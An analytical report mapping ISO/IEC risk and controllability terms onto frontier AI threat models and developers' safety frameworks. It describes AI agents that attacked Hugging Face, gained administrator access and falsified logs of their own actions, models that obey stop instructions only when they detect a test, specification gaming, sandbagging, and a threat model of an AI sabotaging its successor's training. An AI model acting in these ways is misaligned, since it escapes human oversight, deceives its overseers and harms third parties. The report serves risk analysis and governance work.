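For example, an agent that updates a hospital's appointment system might be planning, editing, testing or paused. An engineer sees that it is editing the wrong files. She *engages* control by taking over its control points, which here are a pause button and its permission to write files. Engaging control doesn't yet change what the agent does. She then presses the button, and the agent moves from editing to paused. After fixing the problem, she *disengages* and hands the control points back. A *transfer of control* is a change of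 controller.

ISO/IEC count the resources spent on an intervention and its effects on the outside world as the *cost of control*. This cost includes the engineer's hour, the wasted computing, and any appointments missed because the pause left the database half changed. Transfer has its own costs, such as the 20 minutes she needs to understand what the agent has been doing. ISO/IEC say that transfer should *ideally* take reasonable time and effort and cause little interruption. An earlier statement of purpose, in AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), said more firmly that transfer "should be easily executable".

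The cost of control is a useful idea for frontier AI because people hesitate to stop a system when doing so is disruptive. OpenAI reports that its pause in training and its security work after the July incident brought significant costs and delays. Waiting can also cause harm. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each of 700 agents took one action every ten seconds, they would take 126,000 actions in that time. The definition of the cost of control covers the effects of intervening but not those of intervening late, so a threat model would have to state the effects of delay separately.

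### A system that resists or evades intervention

According to ISO/IEC, an AI system is controllable if it can represent its states to a controller well enough to be controlled, and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Both conditions describe abilities, so on a literal reading, a model that can obey a stop instruction but sometimes ignores it would meet them.

TS 8200 defines an "out of control state", in which a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". It lists interrupted communication, "system defection" (which probably means a defect, not a betrayal), limited resources and security as reasons. The list is open, so a writer could add a model's resistance to control. One could also argue that a model whose training makes it ignore every stop instruction cannot execute one. But that argument doesn't cover a model that obeys when it detects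 signs of a test but may not otherwise. The specification includes methods for testing controllability, and such a model might pass every test.

Evasion is a problem for the condition on representing states because that condition does not explicitly require the representation to be true. METR found that agents in the July incident had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. The best safeguard in TS 8200 is the rule that uncertain states are unsafe. Under this rule, a controller who doubts the records should treat the system as unsafe, even if it appears to be working normally. The rule does not help a controller who has no reason to doubt the records.

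TS 8200 also treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides control from outside. This separation can fail. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an agent with such access might be able to interfere with the tools meant to stop it. A threat model that relies on a stop button should therefore cover whether the AI model could gain access to the button.

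On 19 July, an alert revealed the agents' activity, and OpenAI began stopping the runs. Agents that staff could still stop were not in an "out of control state" as TS 8200 defines it, even though the attack on Hugging Face had started eight days earlier. TS 8200 uses the phrase "loss of control" in its definition of a safe state but doesn't define the phrase itself. A writer who says that OpenAI "lost control" in July should explain whether its staff were unable to stop the agents or didn't know there was anything to stop.

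## How have the terms been extended to general-purpose models?

Since 2023, several research groups and the drafters of an EU code of practice have adapted risk management standards to general-purpose models. They keep the usual steps of risk management and, in places, the exact ISO definitions. They add sources of risk that have no heading in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894, such as dangerous capabilities and a model's propensity to misbehave. Two of the groups also try to quantify the risk. The additions fill most of the gaps in Annex B, but the groups and the drafters don't all mean the same thing by "risk".

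In EU usage, a *general-purpose AI model* is one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. The tasks can all be in one field, so a biology model that solves chemical synthesis equations and writes treatment plans would count.

### A catalogue that standards writers can copy

The AI Standards Lab, a research group, has catalogued risk sources and measures against them in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024). The catalogue has more than 150 entries in seven chapters, which cover model development, evaluations, attacks and failures, agency, deployment, cybersecurity, and the effects of AI on the world.

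The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues uses the ISO definition of a risk source word for word. It takes its definition of risk from the EU AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, as Guide 51 does. Its definition of harm is broader than Guide 51's because it includes a "negative social development", which would cover a stolen election. It uses the term *risk management measure* instead of "control". Such a measure must be designed to lower a risk, whereas an ISO control can also keep a risk at its current level. The catalogue mostly leaves out measures that ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and two information security standards already describe, so it supplements those documents.

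Each entry has a type, a title and a description. These are two of the risk sources, with the descriptions shortened:

| Title | Description |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | An AI system completes a task in a way its user or developer did not want, because the instructions left room for an easier route |
| Misuse of AI systems to assist in the creation of weapons | People use an AI system to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to improve existing weapons, for example by asking it to troubleshoot a chemical process. Filters sometimes reduce the risk, but attackers can get round them |

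Both entries cover topics that Annex B omits. Specification gaming is a propensity, and it describes part of what went wrong in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to get a passing score. The weapons entry combines a dangerous capability with a malicious user.

Entries for measures have the same form. One describes *bow-tie analysis*, a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the preventive controls on the left, and its effects and the later controls on the right. In the catalogue's example, the event is an AI model giving someone information on how to make a biological weapon. Filtering the training data is a preventive control, and vetting customers is a later one. (A developer that vets customers before giving them access would probably put vetting on the left.)

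Gipiškis and colleagues describe what each measure is but not when to use it, because they wanted to leave that decision to regulators and standards bodies. They mark measures still at the research stage as experimental. The chapter on agency, which covers goals, deception and self-copying, lists 12 risk sources but only 5 measures, 3 of them experimental. The catalogue therefore makes it easier for a developer to name a propensity than to find a proven treatment for it.

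Gipiškis and colleagues put the text of the catalogue in the public domain so that people writing standards and codes of practice, especially for the EU AI Act, could paste it into their drafts. Anyone can copy or change an entry without asking or giving credit. Gipiškis and colleagues also avoided copying protected text from other sources, which might have caused trouble later. ISO/IEC's copyright notice, by contrast, generally bars people from posting even a single definition online without permission. Because nobody has to credit the catalogue, it is hard to tell how much of it has ended up in other documents.

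The catalogue does not rank the risks, and its categories overlap. Gipiškis and colleagues intend it as a checklist and warn users not to treat it as complete. That warning matters more for a list of 150 entries than for one of seven, because readers are more likely to assume a long list is complete.

### The Berkeley profile

A *profile* adapts a general risk standard to one kind of technology. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) is a profile for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It adapts and builds on NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Its chapters follow the NIST framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

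The profile adds detail where the standards leave most to the organisation. Nine of its steps are high priorities, which users should treat as a minimum. One is to identify a model's "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses", and the profile's examples include helping to spread biological and cyber weapons. Birch, the imaginary developer that left biology out of its risk assessment, would have to at least consider the subject to follow this step. The word "abuses" also helps to cover deliberate attacks, which the definition of foreseeable misuse in ISO/IEC 42005 covers poorly because it refers to intended users.

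Another step is to ask whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic impacts. The profile lists six factors to consider:

- bias that affects many decisions in the same way
- damage to social trust or democratic processes
- failures that occur in many systems at once
- misuse with a high impact, such as for weapons
- an ability to manipulate or deceive people
- loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world

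Two of these concern correlated failures. If 1,000 hospitals used diagnostic programs built on the same underlying model, a flaw in that model could affect every hospital on the same day, whereas if each hospital had a different program, a flaw in one program would affect only one hospital. An assessor who looked at one hospital's system under Annex B would probably miss this risk.

Developers should check the high-priority steps before making major investments in a model and before releasing it. They should also keep track of important risks that they can't yet measure. When several companies are involved, each should do the assessments for which it has much better information or abilities than the others. For example, the company that trained a model would test whether it can help with virology, while a hospital that uses the model would check what happens when the model reads patients'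 records.

Barrett and colleagues tested their profile's guidance on newer models after the fact and published the results, along with a document mapping the profile to other standards and laws. The tests show that people can apply the guidance, but because the same team ran them, they are weak evidence of how a developer under commercial pressure would apply it.

### From a test score to a level of risk

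ISO 31000 advises organisations to set risk criteria but does not explain how to translate a criterion such as "no realistic chance of a pandemic" into a test score. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) try to explain this in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them work at the non-profit SaferAI. Their framework has the familiar steps of identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment. It also has a governance part that gives each risk an owner and has the board and independent auditors check managers' decisions.

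The first addition is a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Their example of a simpler version is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as in aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

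Two kinds of measurement then connect the risk tolerance to daily work. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, and the most important one is usually the model's score on tests of a dangerous capability. A *key control indicator*, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops, is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. The developer sets them in pairs, so that if the model reaches a given score, the safeguards must reach a given strength.

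Any two of the three quantities determine the third. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster without safeguards, *b* the share of that risk the safeguards remove, and *T* the tolerance. The developer needs

*p* × (1 − *b*) ≤ *T*.

Suppose the tolerance is 1% a year, and experts estimate that a model with a certain test score would create a 10% chance of disaster without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least 90% of the risk to bring it down to 1%. If the next model's risk is 20%, they have to remove at least 95%. If the best available safeguards remove only 90%, the developer can't release the second model, or even continue developing it, without exceeding its tolerance. Campos and colleagues expect this situation to be common, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can more easily limit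 a model's capabilities.

In their own example, also fictional, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tests. The developer must then protect the model to level 3 on a security scale to keep the yearly chance of serious economic damage (presumably above $500 million) below 1%.

The developers Alder and Birch accepted novice success rates of 5% and 50% in the same laboratory exercise, and ISO/IEC 42001 gave an auditor no basis for calling either too high. Under this framework, each company would have to show how its limit follows from a stated tolerance. They could still choose different tolerances, but readers could compare them directly because the two numbers would mean the same thing.

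Several other rules would close gaps in the standards. A developer should leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, so half a page of argument from Birch would not be enough. The developer should also keep a register that records each risk before and after safeguards, which would prevent confusion when two companies use the same word for risk at different stages. Finally, it should run *open-ended red teaming*, in which testers look for dangers outside any set category. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long inputs, which might help with biology by using documents a user supplies even if it learned little biology in training. A threat model based only on the model's training would not cover this risk.

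The estimate of *p* is the weak point. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts in several rounds which tasks a model would have to complete before an attack became, for example, ten percentage points more likely to succeed. They acknowledge that linking test scores to real harm is still difficult, and that developers can't rigorously show with current methods that a given safeguard keeps risk within the tolerance. They also found no method, as of early 2025, that could give strong assurance that a highly capable language model is safe. A developer could therefore fill in every field of the framework and still be badly wrong, although a number with stated reasoning is easier to challenge than the word "moderate".

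Other researchers have reused part of this vocabulary. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, quotes the framework's definition of *risk modelling*, which is the step-by-step analysis of how a risk could turn into concrete harm, and reports that the EU code defines the term similarly.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use *probabilistic risk assessment* to analyze rare disasters. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to, for example, damage to a reactor core, and estimate how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI systems.

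Probabilistic risk assessment usually relies on parts with known failure rates. For example, an engineer can list the pumps and valves in a cooling system and combine their chances of failing. A neural network does not divide into such parts, and an AI system can also fail in ways its designers never thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore make three changes to the method.

In this approach, assessors start from *aspects* of the AI system, including its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields and affordances, and ask what harm each could lead to. An assessor using Annex B might look for problems in the data, whereas one using this approach would look at the model's knowledge of viruses, whether it can order laboratory supplies, and what could happen if it combined the two.

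The second change is that assessors trace each path from an aspect of the system to its effects on society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. The third is that they handle uncertainty by breaking a scenario into smaller steps, recording the evidence and assumptions for each one, and estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example by powers of ten.

Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly chance of an attack lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that it would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths each year is then between

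0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

The upper figure is 100 times the lower one. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure of 1, and the range can still be useful. All of it would be acceptable if the company's limit were 50 expected deaths a year, and all of it would be unacceptable if the limit were 0.01. If the limit were 2, the assessor would need better evidence.

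Wisakanto and colleagues criticise ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 for deferring to the priorities of the companies that provide models, and for failing to quantify risk. The first criticism is fair, given how much each company decides for itself. The lack of quantification is partly due to the standards' purpose, since a standard for organisations of every kind can hardly prescribe a calculation. Wisakanto and colleagues' own method can also be seen as a detailed way of doing the risk analysis that ISO 31000 recommends.

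The team has built a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators that combines the separate estimates into a report card. Most of these estimates would be expert judgements about events that have never happened, so readers should check the recorded assumptions before relying on the combined score.

### How the EU code sorts risk sources

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for companies whose models pose *systemic risk*, which broadly means risk to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a scale that affects society.

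CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that follow the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other systemic risks. ISO/IEC 42001 has no list of compulsory risks.

The code sorts the sources of these risks into capabilities, propensities, affordances and other sources. Capabilities are what a model can do, and propensities are what it tends to do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity and access to tools as an example of an affordance.

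The July 2026 incident shows why it helps to separate capabilities, propensities and affordances. The agents' hacking skill was a capability, their persistence with impossible tasks was a propensity, and the weak isolation that let them reach the internet gave them an affordance. Each needs a different treatment. A developer could train the persistence out of the model and leave the hacking skill for customers who defend their own networks, or it could leave the model unchanged and fix the isolation.

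The types are not fully independent, because a model's affordances can change its propensities. This seems to have happened in OpenAI's later test with the ChatGPT set-up.

The chapter covers models, while ISO/IEC 22989 and 23894 mostly deal with AI systems. Affordances partly bridge this gap because they describe what a model can do once someone connects it to other things.

The table compares Annex B with the code and the other works. The first seven rows are the Annex B headings, and the last four are sources that Annex B has no heading for. The matches are loose, based on meaning, and unofficial.

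| Risk source | In Annex B | Nearest type in the EU code | Related entry in the catalogue | Related idea in another work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Yes | Affordances | AI systems in brittle environments | Wisakanto and colleagues: hazards from surrounding systems |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Yes | Other sources | Reasoning that people cannot read | Barrett and colleagues: loss of understanding and control |
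| Level of automation | Yes | Affordances | Overreliance on an AI system | Barrett and colleagues: means to deactivate a system |
| Machine learning | Yes | Propensities | Learning the wrong goal from the training data | Barrett and colleagues: correlated failures |
| System hardware | Yes | No close match | Sensor drift, under brittle environments | Wisakanto and colleagues: component failures, as in traditional assessments |
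| System life cycle | Yes | Other sources | Harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety training | Campos and colleagues: checks before, during and after training |
| Technology readiness | Yes | Other sources | Competitive pressure to release products | Campos and colleagues: lack of methods for strong safety assurance |
| Dangerous capability | No | Capabilities | Help with making weapons | Campos and colleagues: capability thresholds |
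| Propensity to misbehave | No | Propensities | Specification gaming | Barrett and colleagues: deliberate underperformance in tests |
| Malicious user | No | Other sources | High-impact misuse | Barrett and colleagues: foreseeable abuse |
| Group of agents | No | Other sources | AI agents in finance | Wisakanto and colleagues: failures that involve several agents |

Chin distinguishes between harm a model causes by failing at something people want and harm it causes by succeeding at something they don't want. This distinction explains much of the pattern, since most Annex B headings concern the first kind and the newer lists add the second.

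Annex B's clearest advantage over the code's types is in hardware. A developer that replaced Annex B with the code's types might overlook damaged memory cells, which could matter if its model controls a machine. Using the two lists together would be better.

METR (2025) reused the code's structure in a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer. The framework draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and has blanks for a company to fill in. Like the catalogue, it is in the public domain. METR does not present it as ideal or as necessarily compliant with the code.

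### Are the standards too slow?

One objection to using ISO/IEC terms for frontier AI is that the standards can't be updated fast enough. SC 42's amendment on generative AI was still a draft after 32 months, and the separate guidance that China proposed in 2024 had a target date of January 2027. Under the current rules, if SC 42 started a project on AI agents in October 2026, the draft could reach its final ballot as late as October 2029 without an extension.

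Other bodies have moved much faster. The chairs who led work on the EU code's safety chapter finished drafting it about nine months after their appointment, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. METR last updated its sample framework less than five weeks after the code came out.

The usual reply is that core terms such as "risk source", "event" and "consequence" can stay stable while other documents change, because they don't depend on what the latest model can do. Gipiškis et al. and Chin both took ISO's definition of a risk source unchanged and applied it to problems such as deceptive models. The parts that go out of date are mostly lists and factual claims. For example, the catalogue's entry on weapons includes the claim that current systems do not significantly help attackers. That was a judgement about the models of 2024, so a standard that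 copied it would need regular correction, but the entry's title and description of the misuse would still be usable.

Documents that can be updated faster can handle this kind of change. Barrett and colleagues published the first version of their profile in 2023, and the January 2025 version has more material on deliberate underperformance in tests and on models that can detect when they are being tested. The chairs of the EU code want the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to keep adding guidance as the field changes.

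The reply is partly convincing, but it depends on the faster documents sharing the core, and so far they share only part of it. The catalogue uses the EU AI Act's definition of risk, while Chin, who helped write the catalogue, used the ISO 31000 definition a year later. Campos and colleagues call a model's capabilities a primary source of risk, while Chin classes them as hazards and concedes that the choice is somewhat subjective. These differences are small enough for a careful reader to sort out, but they arose among a few researchers who had all read the standards. A larger group of companies would probably differ more in how they use the terms.

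Errors and one-sided choices are also more likely to survive in the faster documents, because a handful of people can revise a profile or a catalogue without answering objections from dozens of countries. The EU code is a compromise between the two approaches, with few drafters and many commenters. Even the faster documents fall behind developments in AI. The January 2025 version of the Berkeley profile left AI agents to a future edition, and 18 months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

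## How far do developers' threat models use the terms?

Frontier developers follow most of the steps in ISO 31000 but use few of its terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites no ISO or IEC standard, although the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names 42001 as an influence and uses "residual risk" in the standard sense, but it doesn't use "risk source", "hazard" or "risk criteria" when describing risk assessment. Both companies also compare the world with their models to the world without them, and the standards have no term for the difference.

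### Five frameworks set against the standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) is a memo that compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. Ziosi and colleagues chose these frameworks as among the most established, not as the best. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, so the memo covers fewer than half. Several of the memo's 23 authors work for organisations concerned with standards, so they may see more merit in standards than most people do. Ziosi also led the 2026 review of open problems.

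Under ISO 31000, an organisation's risk criteria take account of the likelihood and severity of an outcome. Developers' frameworks use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues found that most thresholds describe a scenario in words, that companies rarely explain their choice of threshold, and that the link to likelihood and severity stays implicit. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations, saying it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the American biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. This analogy explains why there are levels, but not why a particular capability belongs in the third level rather than the second.

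The levels are also hard to compare. In 2025 Anthropic had one threshold called CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another called AI R&D-4, for automated research. It was unclear whether the 4 stood for the same combination of likelihood and severity in both. A company with a limited safety budget would need to know this to decide which threat to work on first.

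Some frameworks departed from this pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, describes numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks in xAI's framework. Meta defined its thresholds by outcome. It could release a model that gave attackers no significant help, would hold back one that gave significant help, and would stop developing one that could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario.

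In the standards, identifying risks means searching for sources, events and consequences. Developers' frameworks mostly start with a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some companies gave their criteria for including a risk. OpenAI required it to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria were similar but did not include measurability.

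Requiring risks to be measurable is questionable, because a developer that applied this test strictly could leave a serious threat off its list until someone invented a good way to test for it. Standards such as ISO 31000 recommend that organisations consider the limits of their knowledge when they identify risks, but the memo found that the frameworks tended not to mention such limits.

Developers also differed in how they looked for new risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Meta held workshops with experts to find new threat scenarios and then designed assessments for them. Google DeepMind promised to keep considering whether other kinds of severe risk might arise. xAI's framework did not include a specific process.

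Most of the frameworks did not define "risk". OpenAI referred explicitly to *marginal risk*, the risk a model poses compared with a baseline, and Microsoft and others seemed to have the same idea in mind.

The five developers relied heavily on tests of their models to analyse risk. They also used threat modelling, but it was unclear how much, and they rarely published their threat models. The frameworks mostly did not explain how a company would combine different results into a level of risk. For example, a model might score 70% on a virology test, testers might get round its filter in 3 of 50 attempts, and an expert might think that few terrorists have the necessary laboratory skills.

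In other respects the frameworks went further than the standards. Anthropic and Microsoft began with a quick check and did a thorough assessment only if the model showed early signs of a dangerous ability. General risk standards rarely include such triggers. Some developers tested a model together with the tools its users would probably give it. Meta also used comparable models to choose its tests, as ISO 14971 allows for similar medical devices. But ISO 14971 requires a systematic study of how differences between the devices could affect safety, and it was unclear whether any AI developer did this for models.

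### Risk evaluation and model evaluation

"Evaluation" is especially easy to misunderstand. A *model evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of 100 questions about laboratory work. In the standards' terms, it belongs to risk analysis because the result helps estimate the risk. *Risk evaluation* is the next step, in which the organisation compares the estimated risk with its risk criteria.

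If a company announces that it has "completed its evaluations" of a new model, an AI researcher will understand that the tests are over. A hospital risk manager may think the company has decided whether the risk is acceptable, when it might not have discussed that yet.

OpenAI avoids the problem in its governance framework by calling the second step a "risk acceptance determination". METR's sample framework uses the same heading, after "risk identification" and "risk analysis". Both documents follow the EU code of practice, so OpenAI probably took these names from the code rather than directly from ISO.

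Guide 51 calls for evaluating risk before safeguards are applied, to determine whether a product needs them, and again afterwards, to determine whether they are enough. Ziosi and colleagues found this distinction in only some of the frameworks, including Microsoft's.

### Safeguards and what remains

Developers usually call risk treatment "mitigation" or "safeguards". Their frameworks include measures rare in AI risk standards such as ISO/IEC 23894, for example filters against misuse and the gradual release of a model so that others can prepare. However, the frameworks rarely explain how a company plans to implement its measures. The memo describes OpenAI as a rare exception with an explicit plan for choosing safeguards and deciding whether they are sufficient.

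Guide 51 also ranks safeguards, with safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. For a model that might help with biological weapons, this could mean leaving dangerous texts out of its training, then filtering its answers, then warning its users. The frameworks tend to sort measures into deployment and security, which shows what each measure protects but not which one a developer should try first.

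Developers have adopted "residual risk" more readily than any other standard term. In 2025 Meta assessed residual risk before deciding whether to release a model, and Microsoft asked whether a model's marginal benefits outweighed its residual risk. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Google DeepMind's framework distinguishes inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk, but this is weaker evidence because the source is an essay on a personal website.

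### The documents in force in late 2026

The frameworks have changed since the memo. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and reached version 3.4 on 8 July. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy's first version matched capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

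Anthropic's current policy has a table with the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. However, if Anthropic had clear evidence that it was ahead with a highly capable model, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

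In ISO 31000, an organisation sets "risk criteria" for its own decisions. The industry column describes what would keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic may decide to go ahead without meeting it. A writer who calls the contents of this table "Anthropic's risk criteria" should therefore specify the column.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi calls flexibility a fundamental design principle of the new version and pays less attention than usual to its exact wording. If he is right, the terms in Anthropic's *Risk Reports* matter more than those in the policy. The company plans to publish these reports every three to six months. The required contents correspond to the ISO steps fairly well:

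| Required in a Risk Report | Nearest term in the standards |
|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess | Scope of risk identification |
| Description of each threat model | Sources, events and consequences |
| Test results and other evidence about capabilities and behaviour | Inputs to risk analysis |
| Safeguards and how well they work | Controls and their effectiveness |
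| "Leftover risk" after safeguards | Residual risk |
| Whether a model has crossed a threshold | Part of risk evaluation |
| Whether benefits justify the risks | Part of the decision to accept a risk |
| Plans for further monitoring | Monitoring and review |

The first row could mislead a reader who knows the standards, because its "criteria" are used to choose which threats go into the report, while ISO's risk criteria set how much risk is acceptable. The policy also uses "catastrophic risks" and "threat models" interchangeably, although a threat model describes how harm could happen and a risk also includes a likelihood.

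In principle, the reports address several of the memo's complaints, because they must describe threat models, discuss how effective safeguards are and assess the remaining risk. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy's web page that the reports "quantify risk". But the policy does not prescribe a scale for likelihood or severity, so two reports could both follow it and still be hard to compare.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe harm and covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the first framework as the foundation and the second as a public document that applies relevant parts of the first. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI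 Act* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with a voluntary scaling policy and a separate framework for legal compliance.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a new model called Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used that threshold. It announced that Astra had crossed it because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

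In ISO terms, the announcement describes a risk source, and reaching the threshold triggers risk treatment. The announcement does not include estimates of how likely an attack is or how much damage one might do. The threshold can still be a good reason for stronger safeguards, but comparing Astra's cyber risk with, for example, the risk of a power station failing would require both estimates.

### Which terms the two companies use

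The table compares all of Anthropic's policy with the parts of OpenAI's governance framework that cover risk assessment, safeguards and the basics of its security programme.

| | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | OpenAI, governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| ISO or IEC standards cited | None | ISO 42001 as an influence on its approach to risk; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 for information security and privacy |
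| Risk source | Not used | Not used |
| Hazard | Not used | Not used |
| Risk criteria | Not used; it has "capability or usage" thresholds | Not used; it has risk tiers and "acceptable levels" |
| Residual risk | Same idea, called "leftover risk" | Used in the standard sense |
| Size of harm covered | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |

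OpenAI's framework uses wording closer to that of the standards, and its meaning of risk is closer to Guide 51's. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept a residual risk. It must also document why a risk is acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. It is still developing an approach to harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference.

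The last row of the table shows why developers need a shared definition as well as a shared word. An attack that killed 100 people would far exceed OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths, but Anthropic might not call it catastrophic. The meaning can vary even within one company, since OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI also uses "control" in two senses. In the security chapter, "controls" are protective measures, much as in ISO 31000. "Loss of control" means that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI arguably lost control by this definition in July 2026, when its agents took Hugging Face's private data and credentials, if that counts as theft, even though its staff could stop the agents once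 they noticed them. TS 8200 does not define "loss of control", so a definition like OpenAI's would be a useful addition.

One rule in OpenAI's framework resembles the rule in TS 8200 that uncertain states are unsafe. The company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. The phrase "crossed the threshold" in an OpenAI report is therefore not proof that a model has the ability in question.

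When developers cite ISO standards, they often do so for security. In 2024 Anthropic planned an executive council to oversee its security programme with an approach to risk aligned with ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard. The same plans describe the vetting of trusted partners as a "compensating control", a term from security auditing. AI companies have probably picked up more ISO vocabulary from their security teams than from the AI standards.

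### A threat model in the standards' terms

One threshold in Anthropic's policy includes a short threat model of sabotage. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Anthropic thinks the danger will first arise within AI companies, where such a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence of their safety. The sabotage would make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

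| Element of the threat model | Standard term | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rely on the system and give it access to sensitive assets | Risk source | Partly covered by "level of automation" in Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 |
| The system can pursue goals and conceal its actions | Risk source | A capability, for which Annex B has no heading |
| Something directs it towards sabotage, deliberately or not | Risk source | Could be a malicious employee or a flaw in training |
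| It corrupts its successor's training or safety evidence | Event | Could go unnoticed for a long time |
| A later catastrophe becomes more likely | Consequence | Is itself a change in a risk |
| Code review, restricted access and monitoring | Controls | Can make sabotage harder or easier to catch |
| Tests of whether the model can or tends to commit sabotage | Risk analysis | Evidence about the risk |

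A team could summarise the table in one risk statement: staff rely on an AI system that has access to training code and can act covertly, so the system could weaken its successor's safeguards unnoticed, which would make a global catastrophe more likely.

The translation helps mainly by separating controls from evidence. Anthropic lists four things that could support a developer's argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. Two are controls: internal restrictions with code review, and monitoring of AI behaviour. The other two are evidence that the models lack the ability or the propensity to commit it. Stopping code review would raise the risk, while stopping sabotage tests would at first only leave the company knowing less about the risk. A list that mixes controls and evidence can make a developer with many tests and few controls look well protected.

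The translation also shows which estimates are missing. Because the consequence is a change in likelihood, the developer needs to estimate two steps. Suppose there is a 2% chance of successful sabotage in a year, and that it would raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 1% to 6%. The sabotage then adds

0.02 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.001,

or a tenth of a percentage point, to the chance of a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and realistic ones would be very uncertain, but the calculation shows that the developer could reduce the risk at either step. For example, independent checks of the next model might catch the damage before it led to anything worse.

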